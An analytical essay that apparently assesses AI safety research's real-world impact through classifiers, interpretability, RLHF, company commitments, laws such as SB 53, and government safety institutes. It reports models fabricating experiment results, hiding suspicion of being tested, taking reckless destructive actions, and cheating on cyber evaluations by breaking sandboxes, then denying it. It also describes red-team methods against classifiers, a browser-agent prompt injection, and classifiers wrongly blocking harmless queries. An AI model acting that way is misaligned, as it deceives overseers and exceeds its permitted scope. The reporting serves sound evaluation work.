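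These failures don't prove that the constitution is useless, because a model trained without one might have done worse. Anthropic could find out by training otherwise identical models with and without a constitution, but the card contains no such comparison.

### Classifiers that screen dangerous requests

A classifier is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, so it can still work when someone has tricked the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind on a released model, Claude Opus 4,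 in May 2025.

By September 2026, Anthropic screened for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifiers flag.

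The best evidence that the system works comes from testers hired to attack it. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the crucial steps. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use, meaning the answers could help both attackers and defenders. The automated attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

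These results are more persuasive than most in a system card because they concern the actual risk, misuse by a determined attacker. But Anthropic chose what to publish about them, and a criminal group or a foreign government could spend much longer than 74 hours.

Classifiers also block a lot of harmless work. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5, released in June, fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 50,000 harmless requests to stop 99 dangerous ones. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Anthropic also found a small loss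 of safety, because the older models that take over flagged conversations behave slightly worse on several measures.

In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

Other companies use similar tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google uses probes to catch misuse of its Gemini models. Meta's framework lists classifiers among its possible safeguards.

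One classifier was also nearly a condition of release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order in over 99% of cases.

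### Interpretability in checks before release

Interpretability could reveal problems that don't show in a model's answers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues took an early step in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) by separating the internal activity of a very small language model into thousands of features that people could understand. By April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview had a section on "white-box" analysis, which examines a model's internals as well as its outputs.

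The September card describes a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in 2026. It converts the model's internal activity at a particular word into a plain English description. Anthropic gave the tool to an AI investigator, which searched transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written.

In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively in its test runs, although it had no means of running anything. The tool described the model's internal state at that point as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In another transcript, the model gave good advice to a simulated user who had become dependent on it. The tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned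 grading.

Findings like the second one affect how far to trust every other test, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, reports that white-box analysis found unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

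There is less evidence that interpretability changes what companies release. Anthropic concluded that none of the September findings pointed to a serious problem. Its investigator looked at transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the check was better suited to explaining known problems than to finding new ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite reporting that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that its internal state represented them as transgressive at the time.

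The checks can also miss problems. *Section 4a*, another unofficial summary, by hugobowne, describes a 24-hour round of tests that alignment, interpretability and security staff ran before Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

Most interpretability is therefore still at the testing stage. The exception is the probe, one of the simplest interpretability tools, which both Anthropic and Google now use to screen real traffic. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticised reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". This criticism is fair for checks before release, but a probe that triggers a block provides both detection and prevention.

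### Has human feedback made AI safer?

Learning from human feedback is the most widely used of the four techniques, but people in AI safety still disagree about whether it has reduced risk. Earlier language models often responded to a question with more questions, because they had learned only to continue text. Learning from human feedback turned them into useful assistants, so developers would have adopted it even if it did nothing for safety. Critics argue that it increased risk by helping to turn language models into products, which attracted money for building more powerful ones.

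Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that simpler methods worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more important. He also thought researchers needed a basic method before they could make progress on harder problems. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the method, so this part of the dispute is unlikely to be settled.

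*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human feedback still works when people struggle to judge the output. The researchers gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading and programming questions. Training on human feedback did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

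This is bad news because the risk that worries many AI safety researchers most comes from models whose work people can't reliably check. It also matters today. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that alignment was arguably working "too well" in cases of psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots, since the chatbots went along with what users wanted.

Training on human feedback has probably made everyday chatbots less harmful. Its spread also shows that safety researchers can produce methods that engineers want, but it is weak evidence on whether anyone knows how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors.

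### Is adoption harder to fake than a paper?

A defender of this measure could reply that deploying a safety technique is a bigger commitment than publishing a paper about it. A paper takes a few researchers' time, but a classifier uses computing power on every request, annoys paying customers and lowers benchmark scores. A company is unlikely to accept these drawbacks for years if it thinks the technique is useless.

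The use of some techniques reveals little about a company's motives. Human feedback, for example, pays for itself by making customers happier, so a company could adopt it for commercial reasons alone. Using a classifier that turns customers away is stronger evidence of concern for safety.

But even classifiers can be good for business. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that its safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. As thezvi argues, without them the public would have had an older, weaker model, not Fable without safeguards. Anthropic loses some requests to the classifiers, but they made the rest of its Fable sales possible.

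*Behold Mythos!* lists two targets of Fable 5's classifiers besides weapons and cyberattacks: building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Blocking these may have safety benefits, but it also protects Anthropic from its competitors. A count of blocked requests would not separate these two purposes.

A high cost is therefore some evidence that a company takes a technique seriously, provided the company doesn't recoup the money some other way. It is not evidence that the technique works, since a company can sincerely pay for something useless. The attacks by Trajectory Labs and Gray Swan are better evidence of whether it works.

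### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' safety practices as a whole rather than individual techniques. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and survey responses from the five companies that returned them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the domains that matched their expertise, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

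| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in Winter 2025 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- |
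| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | D- |

All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. Because the domains count equally, a company's openness can offset the lack of a plan in its overall score. A company with a B+ in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 2.75, higher than any company in the table.

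A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing could also get the same grade on the index as one that doesn't test them. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it can't verify their claims.

The fall in four companies' grades since the winter is weak evidence that their practices got worse. The summer edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some scores by themselves. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F.

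Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, even though their customers can add their own safeguards. Customers can also remove safeguards, so this is only a partial defence. A more sympathetic panel would probably give higher grades, but it seems unlikely to change the order much, because the top company's score is eight times the bottom one's.

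### Commitments that companies weakened

Companies can also abandon practices they once adopted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some commitment to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. By July 2026, according to the index, all four had weakened or dropped it. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

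Someone counting published safety frameworks would have missed this retreat, or even recorded it as progress. Five of the nine companies now have a framework, and according to the index, they had been publishing fuller ones as legal deadlines approached.

There is a reasonable case for making a pause conditional, because if the most careful company stops alone, the danger remains and that company loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said that they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop together under terms that outsiders could verify. But none has offered to pause first, and their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or end it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor on the index's panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release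 new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

A company can also keep a commitment in force while deciding for itself whether it applies. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though this estimate was for a later internal model. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. thezvi also complains that Anthropic didn't specify which results on its biology and cybersecurity tests would have crossed the next threshold.

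Pause commitments were always weaker evidence than a working classifier, because nobody had seen a company carry one out. Outsiders can look for signs of a technique that runs on every request. But a company can promise to pause in a future emergency without having to do anything until the emergency comes, so the argument that adoption is hard to fake doesn't apply to pause commitments.

### Safety tests for AI agents

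An AI agent is a product that uses a model to do tasks with some independence, such as booking travel or filling in forms. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside tests for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

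Some developers may have run safety tests and kept the results private, so the figure of 25 out of 30 measures undisclosed results and does not necessarily show a lack of testing. But Staufer found developers much more willing to publish what their agents can do than how safe they are, and called this a weaker form of "safety washing". If most developers had good safety results, some would surely have advertised them too.

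The index also shows why counting products would exaggerate adoption. Outside China, almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. If the three companies that develop these models train them on human feedback, a survey of agents could record about 20 adoptions of a technique that only three companies chose.

The agents don't necessarily inherit the safety of the underlying model either. Staufer points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. In 2025, security researchers showed that malicious content on a web page could make a browser agent carry out an attacker's commands. The user might have asked just for a summary of the page, so a classifier that checked only the user's request would have found nothing to block.

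## Does safety research reach laws and official documents?

Companies can drop a safety commitment when it becomes inconvenient, as four did with their promises to pause. Laws are harder to reverse, so research that reaches laws and official documents may have more lasting influence. The usual way to measure this influence is to count policy citations, which are references to research in documents by governments, international bodies or think tanks.

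### How databases count policy citations

The largest database for this purpose is Overton, an index of policy documents that opened in 2019. Its software scans each document for text that looks like a reference and extracts details such as the title and year. It then searches Crossref, a registry of academic publications, for the work's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals give their papers. Overton treats a reference as scholarly only if it has a DOI, according to *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022).

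Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Overton had found a scholarly reference in only 7.7% of them, and the share was lowest for governments:

| Source of the document | Share of all documents | Share with at least one scholarly reference |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
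| International organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, such as document repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Think tanks cite research much more often than governments do, so a total that combines both could rise when one AI policy group cites another, even if no official has read the research. Counting only government documents avoids this problem but leaves far fewer citations. Documents about law also cite research less than those on any other broad topic, which makes the method least reliable for legal documents, the most important ones for this question.

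Overton rarely records an invalid DOI. When Murat and colleagues searched four academic databases for the DOIs it had found, 95.3% appeared in at least one. Missed references are a bigger problem, because Overton is designed to miss a reference rather than record a wrong one. Its matching also works best on Western reference styles. English-language documents make up 67% of the collection but supply 83% of the scholarly references, while Japan has many documents but few detected references. Officials may also use a paper without citing it, which no database can detect.

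A field may still have reached policymakers even if few of its papers are cited in policy documents. According to Overton's blog, fewer than 6% of academic papers ever receive a policy citation, and the share ranges from 47% in development studies to 0.1% in drama and theatre. An assessment of AI safety would need to compare it with a similar subject, such as cybersecurity, and allow for the delay before policy citations appear.

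Nobody seems to have published a count of policy citations for AI safety research. Such a count would probably be much too low, because much of the research appears outside journals. A report on METR's website or a post on LessWrong usually has no DOI. The policy database Overton separately records references from one policy document to another, so it could still find citations of a think tank's report, but only if it had already indexed that report.

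### What the International AI Safety Report cites

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of how much a database might miss. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute, and the UK AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contributed.

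The report is written for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 1,451 references, according to a summary by BISI, a political risk group. In Murat and colleagues' data, documents that cite any research cite about 18 works on average. One edition of the report could therefore add as many citations as 80 average documents of this kind, so an annual total for AI safety would depend heavily on whether an edition came out that year.

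In the reference list, an asterisk marks work that an AI company published or that has more than half of its authors at such companies. Some of the other entries name a nonprofit, university or government as the publisher. The following counts sort the first 154 references, which mostly concern how AI models work and what they can do, by asterisk and named publisher.

| Publisher | References |
|---|---|
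| AI companies (marked with an asterisk) | 58 |
| Nonprofits, such as METR and Epoch AI | 9 |
| Universities | 2 |
| Governments | 1 |
| Journals, conferences, book publishers and preprint servers, with no institution named | 84 |

University researchers wrote many of the 84 works in the last row, so the count of two for universities is far too low. The company count is probably also too low, because the list has no asterisk on Ouyang and colleagues' paper on human feedback, which came from OpenAI, or on the 2017 paper in which a mostly Google team introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

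Companies are less prominent in the section on managing risks, where 42 of the 173 new references (24%) have an asterisk, compared with 38% of the first 154. Twelve of the 42 are companies' own safety frameworks, which the section compares in a table. These citations record what the companies have promised and don't show that anyone found the promises convincing.

Overton could easily miss most of this list. Of the first 154 references, 77 are preprints on arXiv, the website where AI researchers usually post papers before peer review. These preprints have DOIs, but Overton searches a registry called Crossref, and arXiv's DOIs are registered with DataCite, as the online record for Bengio's own report shows. Another 33 references are web documents without a DOI, and 10 are conference papers without a registered one. That leaves 34, or 22%, that Overton should find without difficulty. It may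 also find a preprint if a journal has since published it under the same title.

The report also isn't an independent outside judgement of the field. Its writing group includes Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, and the report cites a paper that Stix led on how companies use AI models internally. Marius Hobbhahn, also of Apollo, was an informal reviewer, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. This isn't improper, since any scientific assessment needs people who know the subject, but it makes the individual citations weaker evidence of outside interest. The fact that governments asked these people to summarise the evidence is probably a better sign of the field's standing.

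### How safety frameworks entered the law

An idea can also reach a law without a citation. The best example is the safety framework, a company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Most frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict the model's release and monitor its use.

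Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with advice from METR, then named ARC Evals. METR described the general idea in its own post that month. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments quickly took up the idea, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 developers from several countries signed a voluntary commitment to publish frameworks for their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 companies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

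The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not Meta. For the most advanced models, the code covers testing, risk reduction, security and the reporting of serious incidents. Developers give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of these models. They must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

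California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires more disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and which safeguards they then apply. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

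| Text | Status | What companies disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | A safety framework | The public |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | A framework, reports on the most advanced models and serious incidents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries in some cases |
| SB 53, 2025 | Binding | A framework, a report with each new model and critical incidents | The public; incident reports go to the state |
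| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | A plan for safety controls, and reports from safety teams and auditors | The public gets the plan; a board committee gets the reports |

Two years after Anthropic published its first policy, the policy's main elements had become a legal duty in California. A citation count would miss this, because laws don't list the papers behind them. To find the connection, a researcher can choose a duty in the law, look for the earliest published version of the same idea, and check who proposed it and how it reached the legislators. This is slow, and two researchers could disagree about whether the duty and the earlier idea are similar enough.

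SB 53 keeps only part of the original idea. An if-then commitment specifies what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, but SB 53 requires a company only to disclose a plan and lets it choose both the thresholds and the response, including whether to stop. A company can weaken its framework and still comply if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers outside audits more directly than SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53, it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The text raises the possibility of turning its recommendations into law later.

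Under the accord, companies' internal controls should cover their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with an emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Safety teams and outside auditors check the controls and report to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company could pass a different test.

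The September text had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies can meet the December deadline before an auditor has examined anything.

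The accord is still some evidence of uptake. Bengio and colleagues cite several researchers who had argued for outside auditing because companies can't be relied on to check themselves. Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do such audits, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Personal sympathy is therefore unlikely to explain why the officials adopted the proposal.

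The White House had other reasons to act, however. OpenAI's agents had hacked several outside systems, including an Australian government website, and an election was approaching. In one poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already promised to use independent evaluators, so they had to change little to meet this part of the accord. The White House probably acted in September for political reasons, but earlier work on auditing helps explain the measures it chose.

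### Being cited, being followed and changing a decision

Being cited in an official document and being required by law are separate achievements. Bengio and colleagues cite the paper on constitutional classifiers by Sharma and colleagues in their discussion of content filters, which brings the method to policymakers' attention but doesn't require anyone to act on it. Safety frameworks have gone further, since large developers in California must now write and follow one.

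Showing that research changed a decision is much harder, because one needs some idea of what officials would have done otherwise. The best recent candidate for such a decision is the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, which sought government access to frontier models up to 30 days before their release. Trump had cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety on the first day of his new term. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his administration then spent a year dismantling Biden's other safety efforts. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware, the June order was clearly a response to Mythos and similar models.

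If that is right, evidence about a dangerous capability helped reverse a policy. But the evidence came from a company showing what its own model could do, and it is debatable whether this counts as safety research. The reversal was also narrow. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the resulting policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with no formal safety requirements for developers.

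Outsiders couldn't trace the influence any further, because the government hadn't published the framework for carrying out the order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Researchers may have shaped the framework a great deal or not at all, and a count of public documents would miss any influence they had on it.

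A sceptic could also argue that officials often decide first and look for supporting research afterwards. Suppose a minister has decided against regulating AI and asks an adviser for evidence. The adviser could cite the warning in Bengio's report that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A minister who wanted to regulate could cite the same report's warning that waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. A database would record a policy citation in both cases, though the research changed neither decision.

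This is a serious problem for citation counts, but less so for the wording of binding rules. Deleting a supporting citation wouldn't change what a law does, but deleting the duty to publish and follow a safety framework would remove much of SB 53. Even if California's legislators had already decided to regulate AI, they needed something specific to require, and people working on AI safety had developed it.

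But companies' commercial interests also helped get safety frameworks into law. By 2025, the largest developers already had frameworks, so a law requiring them was easy to follow, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Legislators may have chosen the idea partly because it would meet less resistance than stricter rules. Other industries are also commonly required to publish plans for managing risks, so legislators might have arrived at something similar without AI safety researchers. The thresholds for dangerous capabilities are a more distinctive contribution from safety research.

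Legal adoption is also weak evidence of whether the idea works. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how effective safety frameworks are. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow them, and the frameworks rarely set numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues also consider it too early to say how the new laws will affect the risks themselves.

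## Do government safety institutes show that the field has become established?

A government safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models or researches their risks. Opening one is a bigger commitment than citing a paper or endorsing a voluntary accord, because the government must fund it every year and hire people who could earn far more at a company. That commitment suggests AI safety has become an established field, but the evidence is limited because institutes differ enormously in funding and legal powers, and a government can reorganise them when its priorities change.

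### The main bodies

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute isn't a regulator, so it can't approve or ban a model. It tests unreleased models by working with the companies that make them.

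The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in the same year, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

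The EU's AI Office, set up in 2024 as part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Body | Set up | Legal footing | Access to models | Power over a release |
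|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Part of a ministry | By agreement with companies | None |
| US centre (CAISSI) | 2023 | Part of a standards agency, with no law of its own | By agreement with companies | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Enforces a binding law | The Commission can demand it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Japan and Singapore also set up institutes in 2024. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, so its institute is both a university and a government body.

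The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British budget is therefore roughly $80 million. McAleese guessed that the British institute had 50 full-time-equivalent technical staff in 2025, which would mean a budget of $1.6 million for each of them. Either the guess was too low or most of the money goes on computing, grants and other staff.

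### What institutes have that universities lack

Taxpayers provide most of an institute's funding. The British institute's budget is bigger than what any donor on Manifund's list gave in 2025, except Coefficient Giving, and a fall in AI companies' share prices wouldn't directly reduce it. This makes funding more stable for a field that depends heavily on a few donors with similar investments, although governments cut budgets too.

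Institutes also get confidential access to models. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. This lets testers measure capabilities that safeguards would normally block, which a professor with an ordinary account can't easily do.

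Repeated access also lets institutes follow trends. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. One of its measures is how long the institute's staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The staff could still get round every system's safeguards.

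Companies benefit from granting this access, because skilled testing helps them fix their safeguards and cooperating earns them a government's goodwill. Their cooperation shows that they find the institutes useful, but not that they would still cooperate if the tests threatened a profitable release.

Institutes also offer safety researchers a career outside the companies, though in the United States it may be a short one. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, thinks the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more elsewhere. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to run the centre in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government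 test AI models*, he lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

### How often do models cheat on tests?

A study the British institute published in July 2026 is a good example of its work. Researchers gave five models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of text, called a flag, inside a simulated computer system. Each task had rules and an intended route to the flag. The researchers looked for cheating, which they defined as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut.

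Each model made 475 attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share in which it cheated:

| Model | Company | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Together, the five models cheated in about 260 of 2,375 attempts, without being prompted to. The OpenAI models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for the answer, while the Anthropic models tended to get round the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in.

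With 475 attempts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, or more if many attempts were at the same task. The order of the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably isn't. The institute saw no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating, though five models from two companies are too few to rule one out. It thought that training methods mattered a great deal.

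The researchers also tested two simple ways to detect cheating. When asked what they had done, the models both admitted the behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't work reliably either. Some models wrote hardly anything at the crucial step, and others considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

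The institute relied instead on manual review and a language model that monitored the attempts. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* quotes the institute as saying that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated without being caught. But the institute treats its percentages as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

In one incident, a model acted outside the simulation. The researchers had mistakenly made its task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The institute thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security.

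The study matters beyond cybersecurity because companies and governments use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a model that cheats can look more capable than it is. University researchers could repeat the experiment on public models, but Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. A company could test its own models but would have little incentive to publish a comparison in which a rival did better.

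The institute's later work suggests that supervision is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving were weakening, some faster than expected.

### What changed with the names?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its research is still broader than the new name suggests. In June 2026 the institute published a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. It also runs the Alignment Project research fund.

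In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and sounded much more hostile to the earlier approach. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre's new aims included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. But it was also to keep testing models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, so its core function stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware. Its funding stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 through fiscal year 2026.

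The American institute's second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed even less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 aims almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of a related consortium of companies, universities and other groups. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. Its membership would look impressive in a count of institutions, but outsiders can't tell what the members did.

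### American access to models in 2026

On 5 May 2026, the US centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so all five main American developers were taking part. But within weeks, other parts of the government had taken over much of the centre's role.

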